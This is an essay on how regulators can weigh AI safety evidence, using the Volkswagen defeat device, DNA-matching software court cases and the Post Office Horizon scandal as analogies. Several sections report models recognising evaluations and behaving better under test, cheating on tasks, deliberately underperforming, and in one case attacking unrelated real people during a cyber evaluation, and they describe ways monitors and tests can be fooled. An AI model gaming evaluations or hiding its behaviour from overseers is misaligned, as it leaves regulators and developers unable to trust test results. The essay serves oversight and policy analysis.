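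Recognition also makes a failed test weaker evidence of danger. A failure raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 83% if models can't recognise the test, but only to 32% if they can, because safe models fail by accident as often as before while most dangerous ones now pass. But a regulator can read the transcript of a failure to see whether the model did something harmful or the grader made a mistake. Reading the transcript of a pass helps less, because it looks much the same whether the model is safe or has recognised the test.

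### What a long run without failures proves

Developers often report that a model did nothing wrong in some large number of attempts. Statisticians have a shortcut for such results called the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is because, if each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. A higher failure rate would probably have produced at least one failure.

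So 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. The same rule explains the earlier point that if none of 30 novices succeeded with a model's help, the true success rate could still be almost 10%.

The trials have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question may be closer to a single trial than to 300. The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the product. A thousand clean runs on the rollers would have put the Jetta's failure rate there below 0.3%, yet its emissions were many times the limit when the researchers drove it through California.

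For an AI model, the relevant conditions include the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and anything that makes the situation look like a test. If a model behaves well because it has noticed it is being tested, 3,000 clean trials put an upper bound on its failure rate only in situations it takes for tests, and a regulator cannot apply that bound to ordinary use.

### Suspecting a test and behaving differently

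Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that it is being tested. Current models have a good deal of it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within a few months.

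A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured both the ability and the habit in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When asked about transcripts from a set of scheming tests, the model classified nearly all of them as tests. While taking those tests, it mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be being tested only 27% of the time. The researchers found no such remarks on ordinary tests of ability, although the model could identify those tests just as easily.

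In 96% of cases in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, without being asked, whether it was being evaluated. The figure comes from *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on AISI's December publication, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

That figure does not show that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases, or in any of them. A driver who notices a speed camera may already have been keeping to the limit. Showing that awareness affects behaviour requires comparing behaviour with and without it, and the comparisons made so far have produced conflicting results.

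In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and the charted results cover one task, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

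By contrast, an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found that all six models it examined responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and the correct purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a wrong one. If this holds more widely, what a model infers about the examiners' aims may affect its behaviour more than whether it recognises the test.

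Other experiments are just as divided. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions, and another in which the same kind of change had little or no effect on openly available models' answers. A further difficulty is that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, which Anthropic says sometimes happens with Mythos 5.

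Anthropic also looks inside its models for signs that they recognise they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in the company's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored six or more out of ten for evaluation awareness. On the company's scale, that score means the internal signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made. This is closer to evidence of changed behaviour than a passing suspicion would be. But the system card contains little information on whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much, and a regulator needs that information to decide how far to discount the audit.

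Even the experts who run these tests can disagree about why a model behaved well. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation by AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of the test.

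AISI's investigation of the incident gives a reason to give bad behaviour more weight as evidence than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, using arguments that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer who answers an alarming result with "it knew it was only a test" should therefore have to support that claim.

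*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable. It was sensible not to certify good behaviour on those results, but a regulator that excluded the tests altogether would also lose evidence of any failures they revealed.

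A model that recognises a test of ability can distort the result too. It might deliberately do worse than it could, much as the Jetta ran cleaner during emissions tests, so that its developer wrongly concludes that it lacks a dangerous skill.

### What restores weight

One remedy is to make the test look like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of these simulated conversations as tests, the same share as for real conversations, but classified 99% to 100% of traditional tests as tests. The method generally predicted how often models would misbehave after release to within a factor of two to five.

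Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search, and it did so 21 times as often as the researchers had predicted. They blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulation and the real service, and say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause.

Rare disasters are harder to detect. If a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure. Old conversations are also weak evidence of what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked.

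A regulator would have trouble running this test because the best conversations for it are private and belong to the developer. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from a factor of about 1.8 to about 2.4. The results were still informative, and a regulator could use this method to check a developer's figures. Outsiders can also build realistic test settings. UK AISI built one that imitates a coding assistant working inside an AI company, and models much less often considered that they might be in a test there than in an existing testing tool.

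It is hard to know whether a test is realistic enough. A model that does not mention being tested may still have recognised the test. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that checking any measure of realism requires data on how the model behaves in real use, which is what the test was supposed to predict.

After the scandal, the EPA told car makers that it would add evaluations designed to find defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Testing without warning would not have been enough, and the EPA also had to vary the test. A Jetta given the usual test on the usual rollers would have passed again, even unannounced, because the software responded to the test conditions.

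An AI regulator could open ordinary accounts and mix its questions with normal use, without telling the developer. This would stop the developer from preparing a special version for the examiners, and it would test the model that the public uses, including its filters. But the model can still recognise a question that reads like a test, whoever sends it. The most serious tests of dangerous abilities also require a version without safeguards, which the regulator can get only by asking the developer.

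The road tests were persuasive because they measured what the cars did in traffic. The equivalent for AI is a developer's records of conversations, complaints and incidents. OpenAI acknowledges that such evidence is less affected when models behave differently under test, and that outside evaluators generally cannot get it. Developers can also use incidents to improve later tests. When OpenAI built evaluations from failures it had seen in practice, improvement on those evaluations led to safer behaviour in use.

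But evidence from use comes late. Volkswagen had been selling the cars for several years before anyone measured their emissions on the road, and a regulator cannot delay its decision about a model until it finds out whether people build weapons with it. Somebody also has to notice the failures. Developers increasingly rely on one model to monitor another, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

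Companies can dispute field evidence more easily than laboratory results because no two journeys or conversations are alike. When West Virginia University researchers later tested Fiat Chrysler diesel vehicles, the company objected to comparing road results with a laboratory standard. It also complained, Automotive Testing Technology International reported, that a law firm suing it appeared to have commissioned the work and that the researchers would not discuss their report. The company's request to see the method was fair, even though its American business pleaded guilty in 2022 to a criminal conspiracy over its diesel emissions.

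The road results might have meant only that the Volkswagens were poorly designed, but the cars had appeared clean in the laboratory. Together, the results were hard to explain unless something differed between the test and the road. A regulator could similarly ask a developer to measure the same misbehaviour both in tests and in real use, and require an explanation for any large gap.

In the invented example, a model that passed a test it recognised still had a 19% chance of being dangerous. If it then passed a second, equally accurate test that it could not recognise, the chance would fall to about 1.2%. Five more passes on the first test would lower the chance far less.

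Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. They knew what to look for because they had trained the behaviour into the model. The technique also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have.

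Methods count as independent only if they would fail for different reasons. One method might search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, while another has a person review the same reasoning. Both would miss a suspicion that the model never wrote down, so their agreement would add much less evidence than agreement between a laboratory emissions test and a road test.

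## DNA-matching software: the right to examine a company's method

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen tested cars on the road with portable instruments and did not have to ask the company for its software. A defendant linked to a crime by a computer program is usually in a weaker position, because the program belongs to a company and the result depends on calculations inside it. American courts have disagreed for more than a decade about how far the defence may examine programs that match suspects to mixed samples of DNA. No court appears to have applied these decisions to an AI developer's safety evidence, but an outsider who wants to check such evidence faces much the same problem.

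### How the software reads a mixed sample

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at a standard set of locations, or loci. At each one a person usually has two variants, called alleles, one from each parent. If a sample comes from one person, an analyst can list the alleles and compare them with a suspect's. A sample from a gun that several people have touched is much harder to interpret. Five alleles at one locus might come from three people, two who left two each and one who left one, or from four people, one who left two and three who left one each. In very small samples some alleles go missing, contamination adds others, and the process that copies the DNA creates false signals.

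Probabilistic genotyping software uses a mathematical model to calculate how well different combinations of people and alleles would explain the laboratory's measurements, and reports the result as a likelihood ratio. In the case of Daniel Gissantaner, whom Michigan police suspected of possessing a pistol, the software reported a ratio of 49 million. This means that the DNA profile was 49 million times more likely if he had contributed to the mixture than if he had not. The ratio is not the probability that he held the pistol. His supposed share of the DNA amounted to eight or nine cells, which his roommate's hands could have carried to the gun.

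Most of the arguments about secrecy concern TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, a private company in Pittsburgh. The company has published its method but treats the source code as a trade secret. Its co-founder, Mark Perlin, says at least ten other groups have developed similar software and would find the code valuable. Even the government crime laboratories that used TrueAllele could not see the code, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021).

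### State v. Pickett

In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby, and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route Pickett had taken. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask, but the samples from the guns were not good enough for that method. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software linked him to the revolver as well.

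New Jersey courts still used the *Frye* test of general acceptance in criminal cases, and no court in the state had yet ruled on TrueAllele. Perlin testified for two days at a hearing on whether to admit the results. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code, the outside software it relied on, the design documents, and the records of tests, bugs and changes. Their expert, Nathaniel Adams, had already examined the code of two other DNA programs.

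Perlin replied that the published method and more than thirty validation studies were enough. He said the program had about 170,000 lines of code, which would take a person reading ten lines an hour about eight and a half years. The company offered an inspection under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach of confidentiality. Adams objected that he needed to run the code as well as read it, and to consult specialists in other fields. The company later dropped some of its conditions, but the two sides could not agree on the rest, and the trial judge refused the defence's request.

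In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision and gave four main reasons.

- The validation studies were not independent. Only seven of the 36 had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those and had advised on the seventh. None of the 36 had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method.
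- Reviewers had found faults in similar programs. New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) had passed validation studies, but a review of its code showed that it sometimes left loci out of the calculation without telling the user. The city stopped using it after thousands of prosecutions. A coding error in STRmix, a program from a New Zealand government agency, had affected 60 cases in Australia.
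- Earlier rulings proved little. Eighteen courts had refused access to TrueAllele's code, but they had relied largely on Perlin's testimony, on his studies and on each other. The appeal judges called this a "house of cards".
- Nobody can look up the correct likelihood ratio for a crime-scene sample. A breathalyser's reading can be compared with a blood test, but a likelihood ratio depends on the assumptions in the model, so the court thought the best substitute was to check how the programmers had turned those assumptions into code.

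Under the court's ruling, a defendant can get the code only after showing a particular need for it. The judge then considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything unusual about the case. Pickett had met this test, so the appeal judges told the trial judge to order disclosure under a protective order, which would keep the code confidential and let the court punish anyone who leaked it. They noted that a federal court in California with many high-value patent cases publishes a model order for this purpose, with no automatic financial penalty. Perlin's own estimate of eight and a half years also counted against him, because it suggested that an expert with only a pen could not review the code properly.

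Within two weeks, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that its opinion "relied on incorrect information" (Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021)). STRmix (2021) also said that several of the outside briefs supporting Pickett contained incorrect statements about its software. The trial court issued a protective order on 1 March, and a request for permission to appeal followed three weeks later. Cybergenetics' list of such disputes, *TrueAllele Source Code*, records no later step in the case, so it is unclear whether Pickett's expert ever read the code.

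Few courts have followed *Pickett*. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) identifies 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to TrueAllele's code. The court declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. A Georgia judge also refused to order it in February 2026.

### Courts that relied on validation studies

A month after *Pickett*, a federal appeals court ruled on the pistol in Michigan. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, Judge Sutton (2021) reversed the trial judge's decision to exclude the STRmix result. The trial judge had excluded it mainly because the state police laboratory had not shown that the program worked with so little DNA. The Federal Judicial Center notes that the laboratory had been using STRmix for only about three months. Scientists can test the program by mixing DNA from known people and checking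 whether it identifies the right ones. In one study, which used the DNA of 300,000 people who had not contributed to a mixture, STRmix wrongly pointed to a non-contributor about 1% of the time, usually with a low likelihood ratio. The police laboratory had also tested mixtures with even less DNA than the sample from the pistol.

Sutton rejected the trial judge's view that peer review required studies by people with no connection to the software's developers. Independent studies help, he wrote, but anonymous reviewers also provide a kind of independence, and private companies have produced many scientific breakthroughs. Duke Law's *Amicus Brief in Gissander* (2020) summarises a brief on testing and peer review that a group of evidence scholars had filed.

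*Pickett* and *Gissantaner* conflict less than they seem to. In *Pickett*, the New Jersey court decided what the defence could see before a judge ruled on reliability. In *Gissantaner*, the court decided whether a jury could hear the evidence, and the defence did not complain on appeal about its access to STRmix's code.

A March 2026 ruling on TrueAllele by another federal appeals court created a direct conflict. Police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identity card, and the program gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Judge Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, held that the evidence was admissible and that Anderson had no right to the source code under Rule 702. The defence had the algorithm and a log of changes to the code, and could run the program on the DNA profiles in the case and about 27,000 others. Five programs from other developers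 had given similar likelihood ratios.

Anderson's lawyers argued that programmers make an average of six errors per thousand lines of code. At that rate TrueAllele would contain about a thousand errors, although most might have no effect on a likelihood ratio. One of their experts had seen some of the code under a protective order in an earlier case, *United States v. Ellis*. But at the hearing he identified no error in TrueAllele that affected results, and the defence had not asked for permission to use what he had learned. Bove saw the request for all the code as a "fishing expedition".

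The two courts also disagreed about whose acceptance matters. The *Pickett* court included computer scientists because the evidence depended on software. The *Anderson* court counted only specialists in forensic DNA, reasoning that otherwise almost any science that uses computers would need the approval of software engineers. An AI developer could use the same argument to keep statisticians and security researchers out of a review of its biology tests. A regulator should resist that argument, because a mistake in the scoring software can invalidate a test that every virologist approves of.

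The government's expert in *Anderson* put the chance of error at about one in 146 trillion. By the rule of three, supporting that figure directly would take more than 400 trillion comparisons without a false match. The figure presumably comes from a calculation that assumes the program's model is right, which is what the defence wanted to check. The five similar results are stronger evidence, because five separate programs are unlikely to contain the same coding error, though they could share a mistaken assumption about DNA.

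### What the scientific reviews said

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside scientists who advised the White House, reviewed several forensic methods. The *Pickett* opinion reports that the council thought it "completely appropriate" for developers to evaluate their own methods, but said that scientific validity also requires evaluation by groups that did not develop them. Evaluators should ask whether the method is valid and whether the software correctly implements it. The council called the software promising but not yet sufficiently validated. The national association of prosecutors called the council's findings "scientifically irresponsible", according to Prison Legal News' *Defense Attorneys Seek Access to DNA Matching Software's Source Code*.

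The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government science agency, published a draft review of methods for interpreting DNA mixtures in 2021 and a final version in December 2024. The draft warned that no accepted criteria existed for complex mixtures with little DNA. The final version dropped that warning but still said that too little data was publicly available for an "external and independent assessment". Bove replied that courts had never treated further outside review as decisive. That may be right for Rule 702, which sets only a minimum. A regulator deciding how much weight to give a company's validation studies has no reason to stop at that minimum, and could ask the company for the data.

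### Reading the code and running the program

Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. She says the privilege has little historical basis, harms defendants, and is unnecessary because a protective order can keep companies' secrets from competitors. Her position goes further than *Pickett*, which required the defendant to first show a particular need for access.

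In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth, also a law professor, considers what should replace cross-examination when a statement comes from a machine. Lawyers cross-examine human witnesses to expose lies, poor memory and ambiguity. A program's output can be wrong because of its design, its inputs or a fault, and questioning its operator may not reveal any of these. Roth's suggestions include letting the other side test the program before trial, disclosing its past errors and, in some cases, requiring supporting evidence. Draft Rule 707 covers only some of these suggestions.

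Developers reply that testing the software is a better check than reading its code. Cybergenetics' *Access to TrueAllele Casework Software by Legal Teams* states that "TrueAllele software is best tested by empirical testing", and the company lets legal teams run the program on request. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, which presents the developer's view of *Anderson*, makes a similar argument. There is good evidence for this position. Even the *Pickett* court accepted that testing had first revealed the errors in STRmix, and the FBI-sponsored guidelines for such software call for tests but do not require code review.

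But testing can miss faults like the one in New York's program, which removed a row of data whenever a certain sum of frequencies exceeded 0.97. A tester who didn't know about that threshold might try hundreds of samples without noticing its effect, while someone who had read the code could design a few samples to trigger it. The code may also have changed after the validation study, in which case the study described an earlier version. Reading the code helps testers decide what to test, and running the program then shows how much a fault matters.

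The developers' reply is stronger for an AI model. Nobody wrote the model's behaviour as a list of instructions, and a reviewer could study the billions of numbers that produce it without finding a line like the one in New York's program. A regulator will therefore learn most about the model itself by running it. But the model's evaluation uses ordinary software to set the tasks, give the model its tools, limit its time and score its answers. Reviewers can read that software, and a fault in it could make a dangerous model look safe. The software is also likely to reveal fewer commercial secrets than the model, so a developer would have less reason to withhold it.

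### How AI developers resist disclosure

In the lawsuits over AI and other automated systems that Cen and colleagues examined, companies repeatedly argue that the other side has not shown why it needs the evidence, and that secrecy, users' privacy or cost would prevent disclosure anyway. The researchers call the combined effect a "Catch-22", because people who want access must first show that something is wrong with the system, but often cannot do so without access.

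The study describes a Canadian immigration case in which an applicant wanted to know how a software tool had influenced the refusal of her visa. The government said the tool only displayed information and that officers made the decisions. The court did not order disclosure of the officers' working notes, and the tool's spreadsheets no longer existed because the government deleted them daily. The study also describes the *New York Times*'s copyright case, in which OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on two virtual machines. After the experts had spent more than 150 hours on the work, the search results stored on one machine were lost, and each side blamed the other. When the newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny the facts itself, it objected that they had sent nearly 500 million requests.

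Pickett's lawyers could not show a fault in TrueAllele without first examining its code. They got access partly because an earlier court had opened the code of New York's program, which let them point to a real fault in similar software. Similarly, if one company's automatic grader turned out to miss dangerous answers, an AI regulator would have good reason to inspect other companies' graders before anyone had found a fault in them. A legislature could avoid the problem by giving the regulator access without requiring it to show a fault first.

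Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A company that will not hand over its model might provide detailed documentation and enough computing power for outsiders to run their own tests. They propose a test for judges based on relevance, proportionality and necessity. Regulators could start in the same way, by deciding what the evidence has to prove and then looking for the least risky access that would let someone check it. (A later section covers the levels of access that AI auditors may need.)

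Safety is a better reason for secrecy than competition. If an expert leaks TrueAllele's code, Cybergenetics loses money and a court can punish the expert, but no penalty can undo the damage if someone leaks weapon instructions from a test file. Some of the conditions that the New Jersey court found excessive, such as supervision and a ban on copying, would be reasonable for such files. The danger would not justify stopping the expert from running the test, though, and the conditions would make little sense for a scoring program that contains nothing dangerous.

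### Looking for defeaters

Access is of little use unless somebody tries to find faults, which the defence in a criminal case has an obvious motive to do. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that both internal and external challengers review a safety case with the explicit goal of finding flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. The paper uses the term "defeaters" for doubts that might show the safety case's argument to be wrong.

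One claim the paper examines is, in short, that an AI system, even without safeguards, would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks. Suppose a developer makes this claim about a small model after running it once on each of 40 simulated company networks. An automatic grader recorded no break-ins. A challenger might raise two defeaters.

The challenger first objects that real attackers would try harder, building better tools and making many attempts. The developer could answer by giving an outside team the model without safeguards, a month and a generous budget. If the team breaks into three networks with the model's help, the developer must give up the claim, or add safeguards and argue that those are sufficient. If the team still fails on all 40, there is less doubt, but by the rule of three the true success rate on networks like these could still be about 7%. The developer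 should therefore claim only that success is uncommon.

The second defeater is that the grader may have missed real break-ins. The challenger reads the grader's code and notices that it counts a success only when the model copies a particular file. It would record a failure if the model took control of the network without copying that file. The developer could check for such misses by running the grader on 20 recordings of human experts breaking into the networks by various routes. DNA laboratories test their software the same way, on mixtures from known people. If the grader recognises only 14 of the 20, the developer would have to repair it and score every transcript again. Even if it recognises all 20, it could still be missing up to about 14% of break-ins like these.

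The answers also depend on each other. If the outside team used the faulty grader during its month of work, its failure to break into any network is no longer reassuring. The developer should therefore deal with the grader first.

This kind of dependence makes it harder to put a number on confidence in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a cyber safety case in which all seven components had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the fragment would be only about 70%. This calculation assumes the components are independent, so using the same grader in several of them would make the result unreliable. They conclude that such high confidence would be very hard to reach, though separate lines of argument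 for the same claim might help.

A challenger hired by the developer may also hesitate to press a point that would delay a release. A regulator could choose the challengers itself and pay them from a fee charged to all developers. To discourage trivial objections, it could borrow from *Pickett* and require challengers to explain how each defeater would change the conclusion if it were correct, and what access they need to check it.

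The regulator would still need neutral advice on whether the developer had answered a challenger's objections. In *Gissantaner* the trial judge appointed two experts and relied on their disagreement. One of them was president of the firm that employed the defence's expert, and had already worked on the case for the defence. The appeals court said he was free to testify for Gissantaner but that the judge should not have treated him as independent. An AI regulator should likewise avoid asking challengers to decide whether the developer has answered their own objections.

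## The Post Office Horizon system: who has to prove what

Corey Pickett's lawyers persuaded an appeal court that they should see the program that had linked him to a gun. In England, courts relied on figures from an accounting program called Horizon to convict hundreds of people who ran local post offices. The courts presumed that the program worked, and the accused had to show otherwise without its error logs. AI regulators face a similar choice about who has to prove what when a model's safety is uncertain and its developer holds the records.

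### Convictions based on Horizon

The Post Office, a state-owned company, began installing Horizon in 1999, and the technology company Fujitsu maintained it. Sub-postmasters ran most branches as small businesses under contract. If a branch held less cash than Horizon calculated, the Post Office usually treated the difference as the sub-postmaster's debt. It also brought many prosecutions itself, as English law allows, so it often controlled the investigation of alleged thefts from itself.

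Law Gazette reports that more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015, though other outlets give this as the number prosecuted. Parliament passed an act in 2024 to quash convictions in bulk. Justice minister Davies-Jones (2026) reported in *Letter from the Minister for Victims and Tackling Violence Against Women* that by 23 October 2025 officials had assessed 1,002 cases and identified 611 with quashed convictions.

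Many of the accused pleaded guilty, so no court examined the software in their cases. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, admitted false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, denied theft and went to trial in 2010. The prosecution would not supply all the Horizon data her expert asked for. Days before the trial, the Post Office's lawyers received a report of a fault that had caused discrepancies at dozens of branches, but they did not tell the defence. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

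More than 550 sub-postmasters exposed Horizon's faults in a civil case, *Bates v. Post Office*. They obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which had thousands of entries, after the Post Office resisted handing it over. Experts for both sides then agreed that they had seen strong evidence that between 12 and 29 bugs had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times. Its replacement was better but could still produce them. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's records without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

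The case had settled for £57.75 million a few days earlier, and most of the money went on the costs of bringing it. No single criminal defendant could have paid for an investigation on that scale.

### The duty to bring evidence and the duty to persuade

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The *evidential burden* is the duty to bring enough evidence to make a point worth deciding. The *legal burden* is the duty to persuade the court. For example, a man charged with assault who claims self-defence must point to some evidence of an attack. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not defending himself.

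Under a presumption, a court treats something as true until a party does enough to displace it. A presumption can shift the burden of persuasion or only the evidential burden. English civil courts presume that a married woman's husband is the father of her child, and anyone who disagrees must persuade the court that he probably is not. The presumption about computers shifts only the evidential burden. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), once someone shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on its output must prove that it was.

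In theory, then, Misra needed only enough evidence to raise the possibility that Horizon was faulty, and the Post Office would have had to prove that it was working properly. But almost all of that evidence was in the logs. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that sub-postmasters were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to locate faults themselves. Many also recalled the Post Office's helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem, which kept them from combining their complaints. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof".

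An invented example shows how much depends on the logs. Suppose the Post Office prosecutes 100 people over shortfalls, and software errors caused the shortfall in 30 of those cases. The logs would reveal the error in 80% of those 30, but a sub-postmaster without the logs could find a usable sign of it in only 5%.

| Rule | Innocent people who can show a possible fault | Innocent people left without an answer |
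|---|---|---|
| Presumption, no access to logs | 1 or 2 | 28 or 29 |
| Presumption, full access to logs | 24 | 6 |
| No presumption; prosecutor must check the logs and disclose what it finds | 24 | 6 |

Access to the logs matters far more than the presumption does. With full access, the presumption mainly determines who does the checking. If the logs are missing, the presumption becomes decisive, because the prosecution wins with it and may well lose without it. A company that benefits from such a presumption therefore has little reason to keep good error logs, and even less to share them.

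### Reform of the presumption

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer record inadmissible unless the party offering it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Post Office supported repeal, arguing that prosecutions might fail on a technicality. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. After the repeal, courts fell back on the common-law presumption.

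Restoring section 69 might have helped the sub-postmasters less than it seems, because a requirement to prove that a computer worked doesn't protect anyone if a supplier's employee can meet it with a standard paragraph. In 1993 the House of Lords decided that a store detective who knew how a shop's tills worked could give the necessary assurance without technical expertise. After the section was repealed, Fujitsu's staff continued to include nearly the same assurance in statements for Post Office prosecutions.

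In a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, Baroness Kidron said that ministers in successive governments had resisted reform in almost identical words, warning that nearly every criminal case involves computer evidence and that a change would delay prosecutions. Computer Weekly quotes Jo Hamilton as saying that the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working.

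In a consultation between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. A similar distinction would be useful for AI evaluations. A transcript records a model's answers, but software generates an automatic grader's score, so a regulator has more reason to ask for proof that the grader works. The ministry's own distinction was less consistent, because it also proposed excluding breathalyser readings, which software calculates from a measurement.

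In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, then withdrew the amendment after asking the government to offer an alternative (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). By March the government preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. One peer objected that this "leaves in place the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the March debate. Kidron asked how anyone could contest a glitch without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

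The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). It approved a narrower draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. That draft was meant to make parties comply with existing conditions on hearsay. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, do not amend the part on hearsay. More than six years after *Bates*, Parliament had repeatedly debated the presumption but had not removed it.

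### Should AI developers have to prove safety?

A rule that a company may release a model unless outside testers find something wrong also creates a presumption that the model is safe. It puts the evidential burden on the testers, although the developer has most of the information they would need. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay on AI evaluations, argues that developers should instead have to provide evidence of safety for a government body to review.

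The essay gives three reasons for its position. First, a wrong decision to release could permanently disempower or destroy humanity, while a wrong decision to wait would delay the benefits by years or decades. Second, evaluators may never have tests that reliably catch every danger, particularly if a model hides its intentions. Third, developers have more money, expertise and access than outside auditors. The essay compares this with drug regulation, in which companies do the research and wait for approval before selling a drug.

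That last reason applies Lord Mansfield's maxim to a whole industry, and the Horizon case is strong evidence for it. The argument about stakes is more disputable, because someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, or that delay would cause many deaths, will weigh the two mistakes differently. Drug regulation does not settle the dispute either, since critics blame the FDA both for keeping useful medicines from patients and for approving weak ones.

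Opponents reply that the proposal, taken literally, would ban AI development. No developer could supply a proof of safety for a frontier model, because nobody knows what one would look like. The essay mentions research into what evidence would show safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", but concedes that there are no concrete answers yet.

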